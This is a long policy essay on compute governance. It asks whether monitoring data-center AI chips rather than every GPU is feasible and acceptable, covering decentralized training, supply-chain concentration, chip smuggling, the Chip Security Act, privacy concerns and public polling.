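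Researchers disagree about whether training over the internet will catch up with frontier training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites researcher Ege Erdil's view that training a frontier model on ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. In its December 2025 article, Epoch AI was more optimistic about the engineering but doubted that decentralized projects could gather enough hardware. The largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

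Epoch AI thought decentralized projects could keep growing rapidly for another three to six years, judging by the size of two existing networks. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, it could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. The money invested in Bitcoin mining would buy a data center capable of a frontier run, but Bitcoin, unlike a volunteer project, pays its participants. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized projects would not reach the frontier this decade even if they kept growing at the current rate, though they might not be very far behind.

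The results from 2026 fit this view. Slow connections no longer rule out training over the internet, but nobody has shown that the methods work with tens of thousands of participants. A regulator could also find an open project from public information. Pluralis, for example, displayed its run's progress on a public website, required contributors to identify themselves with an account, and checked every machine before letting it join. A state that secretly assembled gaming cards in its own buildings would be a more serious problem, and it could give the cards much better connections.

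### Data centers that train together

The big AI companies have plenty of data-center chips but cannot always get enough electricity in one place, so they use similar methods to link several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that companies had already trained several frontier models this way.

Splitting a training run between distant data centers can slow it only slightly. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on roughly 3,000 GPUs in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96% of the speed it got in a single data center. Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with fast optical fiber so they can train as a single system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* proposes spreading frontier training runs over smaller data centers, for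 example next to power plants with a few hundred megawatts of spare capacity.

Google has shown that companies may not even need special fiber. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for the usual method. The method can also combine different generations of Google's TPUs in one run.

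None of this involves gaming cards, so the distinction between gaming and data-center chips still holds. Shavit pointed out that his inspections would still work because they sample chips wherever they are. But developers could get around a rule that measures one building at a time, as Biden's executive order did and the November 2026 rule does not, by splitting training across several buildings. Google's method makes this easier because the buildings no longer need special fiber between them to train one model.

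### Has reinforcement learning changed the picture?

In 2023, most of the compute for a language model went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which tolerates slow connections much better than pretraining does.

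Each machine can work through its problems alone. It needs an occasional copy of the updated weights and sends back only text and some related data. The copy can be a few updates old, so the machine can keep generating attempts while the next copy downloads. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

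Gaming cards also compare better at generating text for reinforcement learning. The speed of this work depends largely on how fast a chip can read its own memory. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 reads its memory a little over three times as fast as an RTX 4090, a much smaller gap than the one in interconnect speed. Reinforcement learning has therefore weakened the argument based on interconnect.

Distributed reinforcement learning still needs well-connected hardware. A machine has to hold the whole model to generate anything. Three RTX 4090s could just hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 28 of them, with fast links between them, even at 8 bits. The smaller group of machines that updates the weights also still exchanges a lot of data. INTELLECT-2 started from a model that another company had pretrained, and Prime Intellect went back to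 a centralized cluster for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

A developer could plausibly use scattered gaming cards for the inference part of reinforcement learning and a modest data center for the rest. A regulator who counted only the data center's operations would then underestimate the run's total compute, by a factor of five if the split matched INTELLECT-2's.

### Do frontier models need very large runs?

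Shavit acknowledged that researchers disagreed intensely about whether the most capable models would continue to need large-scale training. He noted that many breakthroughs had come from larger models and more data, and that some abilities seemed to appear only at the largest scales. But developers could often achieve any one narrow ability at a much smaller scale. He also took leading companies' growing investment as a sign that industry insiders expected to need more compute.

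He was right on that last point. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Grok 4 used 25 times as much as GPT-4. Companies would be unlikely to spend that much if they knew a cheap way to build an equally good model. This supports the premise only for models at the frontier at the time, because the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling.

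### Harm from models below the frontier

The premise that the most serious risks come from frontier models is the hardest to test. Shavit argued for it on the grounds that new abilities tend to appear in these models first and that society needs time to adapt to them. Sastry and colleagues likewise thought that compute governance suited dangers from a small number of very large general models, but they also gave examples of dangers it would miss.

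Specialized models can take very little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy, took less than 10^23 operations, under a hundredth as many as GPT-4. A thousand RTX 4090s could perform 10^23 operations in a little over three weeks. Biden's order set its lower reporting threshold, also 10^23 operations, for models trained on biological data because they might help someone design a biological weapon. The order's threshold for clusters was far too high to reveal who was training such models, so the government would have had to rely on developers to report them.

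Changing an existing model costs even less. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

Running a trained model may not require special hardware. By 2023, the image generator Stable Diffusion could run slowly on a phone. A biological model might be dangerous after only a few uses, since a user can already learn a protein's shape from a few runs of AlphaFold. A frontier model is usually too big for one gaming card, but someone who had copied its weights could run a compressed version on several cards.

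The concessions are serious, but they do little to support tracking every GPU. A sales record would show that someone was one of millions of people who bought a graphics card, but not whether they used it to remove a model's safety training. To find that out, a government would have to monitor what people do on their own computers. Sastry and colleagues wanted other policies for these cases, and suggested using the more powerful models trained on monitored hardware to prepare defenses before similar abilities reached unmonitored hardware.

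## Does a concentrated supply chain make tracking feasible?

Even if frontier training needs data-center chips, a government can monitor those chips only if it can find them. In 2023, supporters of the narrower proposals argued that so few companies made the chips that monitors could follow each chip from the factory. Fewer than two dozen fabs (chip factories) were advanced enough to make them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of advanced production. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for AI chips.

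Heim was cautious about relying on this concentration. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in June 2023, he distinguished it from the lasting properties of compute. A chip will always be a physical object that people can count and that two owners cannot both have, but concentration was a "state of affairs" that could change. Sastry and colleagues, including Heim, later listed concentration alongside three properties that are more durable: compute is easy to detect, withhold and measure.

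### From design to data center

Concentration has weakened most in the design of data-center chips, the first step in making them. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the AI computing power that the leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, followed by Google with about 22%, AMD and Amazon with 5% each, and Huawei with 3%. Part of the drop from 90% may come from a difference in counting, since Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers and market sales figures can leave those chips out. But Google is also growing fast. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

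TSMC makes most of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Epoch AI still puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90%. ASML remains the only maker of EUV machines, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. TSMC then mounts the logic die and the memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a packaging method called CoWoS.

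Epoch AI estimates that a logic die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about eight weeks before. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into machines, and it takes roughly another three months to get them running in a data center. Monitors who counted at each step would have several chances to notice anything missing.

| Step | Who dominates it | Do gaming cards depend on it too? |
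|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with Google second | Yes, on Nvidia |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | Yes |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, about 90% | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | No |
| Ownership | Five US companies, 71% of computing power | No |

### Which steps are specific to data-center chips?

Concentration in chip design and fabrication is a reason to think chip tracking could work, but it doesn't favor tracking only data-center chips over tracking every GPU. According to Nvidia's specifications, TSMC makes the RTX 4090, a gaming card, on the same process as the H100. If TSMC and Nvidia had to report every die, a government could count gaming cards at the factory about as easily as data-center chips. Yudkowsky could have used the 2023 figures to support his own proposal to track every GPU.

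The memory and packaging steps favor the narrow target. Epoch AI calculates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The rest of the logic went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their packaging share lower, at 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity, but that is still far above their share of logic.

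Monitoring would be more practical at the packaging plants than at the fabs. Monitors at the fabs would have to sort through 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers a year, about seven out of eight of them unrelated to AI data centers. At the packaging plants, they would see around 600,000 wafers, most of them for AI chips.

A rule could also define data-center chips by whether they use HBM, instead of by how the seller markets them. This definition would include the second-hand A100 and the DGX Station, and exclude the RTX 5090 and the warehouse full of RTX 4090s, which use ordinary graphics memory. It would also wrongly exclude Nvidia's L4 and L40S, which are data-center cards with graphics memory. A designer who avoided HBM to escape the rule would sacrifice performance, because according to Epoch AI conventional packaging cannot provide the dense connections that modern AI chips need. Nvidia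 sacrificed much less performance when it slowed the interconnect of the A800 and H800.

The three memory makers would also have little trouble identifying their customers. All three have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

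### Few owners and large sites

Data-center chips also have far fewer owners than gaming cards. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. Ownership has therefore become more concentrated since the 2023 "state of affairs", while chip design has become less so.

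A rule that tracks chips from the point of sale would miss most of Google's TPUs, which never went on the market. In total, Google's TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s. To include them all, a registry would have to record chips when they leave the packaging plant or when their owner installs them. A list of owners would also leave out some of the most important users, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. To identify those users, the regulator would need customer records from cloud providers.

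Large data centers are also few in number. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Heim estimated that there were about 140 data centers of all kinds above 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten quote Pilz and Heim's range of 335 to 1,325 for those above 10 megawatts. That range is probably an undercount because it misses company-owned and Chinese sites.

AI data centers have since grown much larger. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment and the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. An inspector could visit the five sites with the most computing power in a couple of weeks, and together they have the equivalent of about 4.9 million H100s, equal to almost a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025.

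Gaming PCs have nothing comparable to inspect, because they plug into ordinary wall sockets in millions of homes and a fan is enough to cool them.

### How many chips can outsiders trace?

A concentrated supply chain helps mainly with chips that have not yet left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat tracking new chips and finding existing ones as separate problems. They expect tracking new chips to work, partly because governments could in the worst case halt production at the few plants that make them. They are judging only technical feasibility. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia apart from state-owned firms, so a government that tried to stop their production would face many non-technical obstacles.

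A review of eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them found that seven included a registry of chip locations. Only three included inspections of fabs, even though fabs are among the places where a concentrated supply chain would help inspectors most.

Koopmanschap and Barten report from Epoch AI's data that 15.7 million of 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips, or 78%, can be traced to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Only 15% of all 20.2 million chips were in facilities that Epoch AI had located.

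The 20.2 million figure appears to be in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates one million H100-equivalents with about 5% of its total, and another Epoch AI analysis uses exactly 20.2 million as a total for computing power. The number of physical chips is also close to 20 million, so confusing the two units hardly affects the total, but it does affect the estimate of missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further research, whereas a million H100-equivalents could be as few as 400,000 chips of the newest types.

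Epoch AI "traced" chips by estimation rather than by following serial numbers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its researchers estimate total sales and then divide them among owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the data do not show which country a chip is in. The untraced chips are not necessarily hidden, since many probably belong to smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own models, and national laboratories. Nvidia's sales records would presumably show who owns many of them.

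The 15% figure for located chips is badly out of date:

| Date of estimate | Share of AI computing power in located sites |
|---|---|
| Figure in Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026 | 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 44%, at 86 sites |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% |

The March figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center*, and the September figure from its *AI data centers*. The rapid rise mostly reflects more searching. The latest figure is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers.

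Epoch AI finds candidate sites in news reports, permits and satellite images, then looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. It estimates computing power from the size and number of the cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. The method works less well for sites below 100 megawatts and for standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

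A private research group with no legal powers has found roughly half of the world's AI computing power, which is encouraging for a regulator who wants to watch the largest sites. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could catch cheating, because most of the located sites are in the United States and their owners weren't trying to hide them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales also leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs, so these figures don't show how many of those GPUs a government could trace.

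### Smuggling

Smuggling into China gives an idea of what happens to chips after they leave the concentrated part of the supply chain. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 combines two estimates. One, based on allegations that buyers or middlemen diverted chips from legitimate supply chains, came to about 530,000. The other, based on the number and size of sellers in China, came to about 700,000. Specific public allegations add up to nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes known, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

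The median is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But if someone gathered all 660,000 chips in one well-connected cluster and ran them at 30% of full speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days and match the training compute of Grok 4 in a month. The chips are actually scattered among many buyers, but a monitoring scheme that missed 3% of all chips could still miss a frontier training run, depending on who had them.

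Most of the known cases involve intermediaries. US prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. A registry that recorded only the first buyer would have listed the front company as the owner.

Comparing a company's GPU imports with its inventory can reveal a gap. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though it doesn't prove that they went to China. Trade statistics can show a similar gap for a whole country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

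No government had a registry, so this doesn't show that chip tracking failed. But it suggests that concentrated production helps little unless someone keeps checking on the chips after they leave the factory. Gaming cards would pass through thousands of shops and resellers from the start, and a government would have to keep checking on millions of owners.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling harder. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that helps show whether someone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company and location checks by "ping" among the options.

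In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Slow equipment can make the chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer as long as the secret key that signs the reply is still inside the chip. With several servers, the method can often confirm that a chip is in the right country, but it cannot reveal what the chip is computing.

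The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the evidence is his account of private conversations. His account is still plausible, because Nvidia had the most technical knowledge and a commercial reason to keep quiet.

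The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in it. The inspections are "periodic", which would let an owner prepare for them, whereas Shavit's plan relied on inspectors choosing chips at random. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements. The department could choose an option other than inspections.

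By early December 2026 the bill was still not law, but senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members wanted to include in the defense bill.

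Even if it passes, the act would help enforce export controls but would not create the kind of registry that Balwit or Heim had in mind. The committee's text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where the act would not apply. A company there could assemble any number of chips without anyone checking their location. But the act would give manufacturers and the Commerce Department experience with checking the location of many chips, and a later registry could use the same technology.

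### Chinese chips

Monitors at TSMC's plants would not see chips China makes for itself. Chinese production is the clearest sign that concentration could end. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in the year to April 2026 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. This happened partly because official Nvidia exports had paused.

Huawei still accounted for only 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with nearly 3 million for Nvidia. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had been falling. A later Epoch AI estimate, which uses customs and production data to infer where chips ended up, puts China's share of the total since 2022 at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips.

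China's main difficulty is manufacturing. The think tank IFP, which favors restricting exports of powerful AI chips, argues that Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies withhold the necessary equipment. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

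Memory may be an equally tight limit. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new export controls blocked such sales. That would be enough for 1.4 million chips at five stacks each, as in an H100, though some Chinese designs use more. A tracking scheme that starts today would miss any chips Chinese companies have already built with this memory.

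In 2023 Heim suggested that the United States and its allies could supply chips only to buyers who followed their rules. The more they restrict supply this way, the more reason China has to build a separate supply chain, and the smaller the share of chips that a count at TSMC's plants will cover. Sastry and colleagues listed such decoupling among the risks of compute governance. An agreement that included China would also need monitors in Chinese fabs, which the Chinese government would have to allow.

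Large Chinese sites would still be hard to hide, because they need a lot of power and cooling no matter who made their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7% of that of Colossus 2. That is about the size at which Biden's executive order would have required an American owner to report.

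## Is narrower monitoring less intrusive and easier to accept?

The third reason for leaving gaming cards alone is that monitoring data centers intrudes less on people's lives than tracking every GPU, so governments could get such monitoring adopted. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people sometimes support drastic measures and reject mild ones. The companies and foreign governments that would have to cooperate also have their own interests.

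### Leaving personal computers alone

People can do harm with small models, or with copies of large ones, on ordinary hardware, so a government might want rules for personal computers too. Shavit argued that fully enforcing such rules through the hardware would mean policing what citizens do on their own machines, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He preferred to regulate how companies create the most dangerous models and to leave later misuse to other laws. He also saw an advantage in his plan's inability to prevent small-scale training, because it would give an authoritarian government less scope to abuse the plan.

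This is a strong argument against monitoring how people use their computers, but a weaker one against the proposal in TIME to "track all GPUs sold." A record of GPU sales would contain millions of gamers' names but wouldn't show what they ran, whereas Shavit's firmware would copy data from inside a working chip. Monitoring data centers would therefore involve far fewer owners but much closer scrutiny of each.

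A sales record would probably not have been enough for Yudkowsky, though, because he also wanted a cap on training compute that would fall over time. Once a few gaming cards could exceed the cap, a government would have to find out what people were doing with them, and Shavit's objection would then fully apply.

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin raised a related complaint with Heim. Because chips have many uses, Wiblin said, a government that regulates AI through compute might end up regulating all compute and annoying many other industries. Heim agreed that regulating all compute would be hopeless, since even a lightbulb may contain a processor. But he had in mind data-center chips, which use around 500 watts, far more than a phone could supply or cool. He said nobody cares about the AI chip in your phone. Wiblin suggested calling the idea "supercomputer regulation", and Heim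 happily adopted the name.

### A small share of chips but a large share of computing

Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-center AI chips, the target of narrower monitoring, made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022 and about 1 in 400,000 chips of every kind. They count as high-end any chip made with a 7-nanometer process or finer.

They conclude that rules for these chips would leave the overwhelming majority of chips alone, which is clearly right. They also call the chips and large data centers a "minute fraction" of all computational activity, and the estimate doesn't show that, because it counts an H100 and the controller in a washing machine as one chip each. If a fraction s of all chips are r times as fast as the average of the others, their share of total computing power is:

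sr ÷ (sr + 1 − s)

If data-center chips make up 1% of all chips and are 100 times as fast as the rest, they provide about half of total computing power. If they are 1,000 times as fast, they provide 91%. These speeds are only illustrations, and the real share depends on which kinds of calculation are counted. Data-center chips also tend to run around the clock, while most laptops are idle for much of the day.

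Many people use these chips, though few own them. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce sends the question to a data center, so an exemption for personal computers does not protect it. Sastry and colleagues note that most of their measures are aimed at companies that develop models, not at consumers. A chip registry would contain no conversations, but if a cluster with Cankaya and colleagues' recording devices ran a chatbot, the operator would have to store users' questions and send a sample of them to a secure facility for checking.

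### What monitors could learn

AI companies increasingly keep their training methods secret, including how much compute they use. According to Sastry and colleagues, only select employees may know some of the details a regulator would want. A competitor or rival government that obtained these details could work out how much it would have to spend to build an equally capable model.

Cloud providers are secretive about their hardware. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from the largest cloud companies. None would or could say how many GPUs any provider had in a particular place. Even the simplest registry would therefore need information that companies guard closely. Similarly, an inspector who enters a military data center only to count chips may see other things that the government wants to hide.

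Collecting less data can reduce these risks. Sastry and colleagues argue that if providers checked only the direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power, consumers would bear almost no privacy burden. They give Biden's 2023 order as an example. The order's reports on large training runs fit that description, but its identity check for foreign cloud customers had no size threshold, which shows how easily a government can add a broad measure to a narrow one.

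Another way is to give inspectors only the result of a check. In the simplest version, this would be a yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules. Arms-control researchers have developed "information barriers" that work like this for nuclear warheads, confirming that a country is keeping to an agreement without exposing other secrets. Shavit's hashes and trusted cluster apply the same idea to training.

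These methods were far from ready in 2024. Sastry and colleagues, who favor studying such measures, conceded that monitoring workloads with current techniques was "likely unacceptably intrusive in the international context". That concern applies to data-center monitoring, which rival governments would object to even if it didn't affect gamers.

Some technical shortcuts would also make monitoring more intrusive. Shavit's firmware has to locate the model's weights in a chip's memory. He suggested that inspectors might be able to work out the location afterwards from a record of the code. Otherwise, developers could submit their code to a trusted server, and the chip would run only code that the server had approved, much as an iPhone runs only approved apps. Shavit called this option more invasive. Developers would need permission before running their code, rather than just having a record kept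 of what they ran.

### Who gains power

Even monitoring that leaked no information would give new powers to whoever controlled it. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing could help a government suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities, and that companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors. On these dangers, they cite 2023 criticism by the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the open-source AI developer Jeremy Howard. They also draw on Thierer's earlier work to raise an economic objection, that digital technology has contributed so much to growth partly because people can usually use computers without asking permission, and requiring licenses for computing would take away some of that freedom.

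Licenses could be especially hard for open-source developers to get. Heim described two kinds to Wiblin. One, like a driver's license, would certify a company as a responsible developer. The other would certify a finished model after safety tests, and cloud providers would refuse to run a large model without it. A big company could assign staff to the application, but a loose group of volunteers might have nobody to apply, pay for the tests or take legal responsibility for the model.

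Wiblin raised the fear, common in Silicon Valley, that the leading companies would use regulation to keep small firms out. Heim replied that the rules he had in mind would apply to only a handful of companies. That is a good answer for a start-up far below the threshold, but not for an open project that wants to compete at the frontier.

Critics who focus on competition are more concerned about the power that companies already have. In *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Vipra and Myers West argue that a few firms' control of chips and clouds increases both their economic and their political power. Start-ups depend on these firms for computing, and the firms have a strong incentive to lock them in. Vipra and Myers West noted in 2023 that groups with very different goals were starting to treat compute as a means of achieving them, including people who wanted export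 controls to reduce existential risk and who, in the report's view, ignored nearer harms. The report calls for careful calibration of any such policy, and its own suggestions include antitrust enforcement.

Their argument shows a problem with know-your-customer checks, though not with inspecting large data centers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell their own AI services, so the checks would have them policing some of their competitors.

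Shavit, by contrast, saw monitoring as a remedy for concentrated power. He thought ordinary citizens should worry about private companies that hold huge numbers of chips without meaningful oversight. Monitoring works best as a remedy if inspectors are independent of the companies, as in his plan. A scheme that relies on cloud providers' own reports gives the public a much weaker check on them.

Power would also be uneven between countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the places where six leading cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, offered GPUs in October 2023:

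| | Cloud regions with GPUs | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 8 |
| All other countries | 52 | 1 |

A cloud region is a group of connected data centers in one area. Only 30 countries had a region with GPUs. A country without one has no local facility to inspect and would have to rely on rules that other governments make and enforce. The count leaves out Google's TPUs and companies' private clusters, and it treats a region with a few GPUs like one with thousands. The experts in the study expected American regions to have more GPUs of any given type, so the gap between the United States and other countries was probably wider than the count shows.

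Sastry and colleagues propose several safeguards besides the exemption for small-scale computing. Governments would use controls on compute only against harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. They would review thresholds and lists of covered chips at least once a year. Ideally, a statute would limit what information regulators can demand and from whom, and provide for court appeals, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and public reports. These limits are sensible, but they depend on the government they are supposed to restrain. Courts and public reports would be weakest in the authoritarian states that Shavit worried about.

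### What polls show

Neither Shavit's ethical argument nor Heim's reply to worried GPU owners included evidence of what the public would accept. Heim thought most people would agree to regulate the few companies at the frontier, but he called it "quite a stretch" to expect everyone to accept rules that apply before a model exists, when nobody can yet point to anything dangerous it does.

Pollsters have since asked Americans many questions about AI but few about chips. The poll closest to this topic is from June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 60% of likely voters supported the Chip Security Act and 15% opposed it, with support highest among Republicans, at 68%. But the question described the bill as a way to detect chips on their way to banned countries or users, and the institute's director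 concluded that voters see advanced chips mainly as a matter of national security.

An earlier AI Policy Institute survey, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, found even more support for restricting Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, with 73% in favor and 9% against. Someone could support both measures and still object to a federal registry of American data centers.

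Large majorities also support oversight of AI at home. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or higher, and 48% chose 10. This is probably the best evidence of public support for oversight in general, although the question left out what the monitors would look at and what monitoring would cost.

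Many people even say they support measures much stricter than monitoring. The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, summarized in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, found 64% support for a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Such a ban is closer to the shutdown Yudkowsky proposed than to anything the compute-governance researchers proposed. If the figure is right, strict measures can also be popular.

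But such answers depend on how the question is worded. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when the question asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, so the wording must have changed some answers.

Americans are less sure whom they want in charge. The Sentience Institute's respondents trusted government less than any other part of the AI world they rated, including the companies. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who did choose preferred a multinational or public-private partnership. People who thought monitoring was more important were also more likely to prefer the multinational option. This is mildly encouraging for an international chip registry, though the question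 was about who should run AI systems rather than who should inspect them.

In a September 2023 survey of 1,006 adults, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) found that 75% thought big technology companies should not have so much power over AI, with almost no difference between the parties. This suggests that voters would welcome inspections of those companies' data centers but might be uneasy about making them gatekeepers.

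Data centers have also become unpopular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed having one built near them, up 12 points from four months earlier. Few of these people would likely defend the owner's privacy against an inspector. But they were objecting to construction, which a registry of the chips inside would not address.

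None of these polls asked people to choose between monitoring data centers and tracking every GPU. People would plausibly accept the narrower measure more readily, especially if they own gaming cards, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What governments adopted

Biden's order is better evidence that narrow monitoring was politically possible. Seven months after the TIME essay, the United States government told owners of very large clusters to report them and left gaming PCs alone. Some industry leaders had already endorsed part of the idea. Heim mentioned that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a compute threshold for licenses in testimony to Congress.

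Trump's revocation of the order shows how little protection reporting on clusters had without a law from Congress. It isn't evidence that the public had rejected such reporting, since the order dealt with much besides compute. Later American measures have mostly concerned China, the area where polls on chips show clear support.

### Nvidia's objections

Exempting gaming cards has not kept them out of the political argument. On 13 January 2025, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that the Biden administration's new AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". In another statement, quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*, he said it would control "everyday datacenter computers".

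Nvidia's gaming cards and data-center chips share technology, but that doesn't mean the rule would have affected gamers, and Finkle didn't quite say it would. Nvidia also stood to lose a lot of sales. Still, his wording undermines the distinction between data-center chips and consumer hardware that was supposed to make monitoring acceptable. If voters think of an H100 server as an everyday computer, they may see little difference between regulating data centers and regulating PCs.

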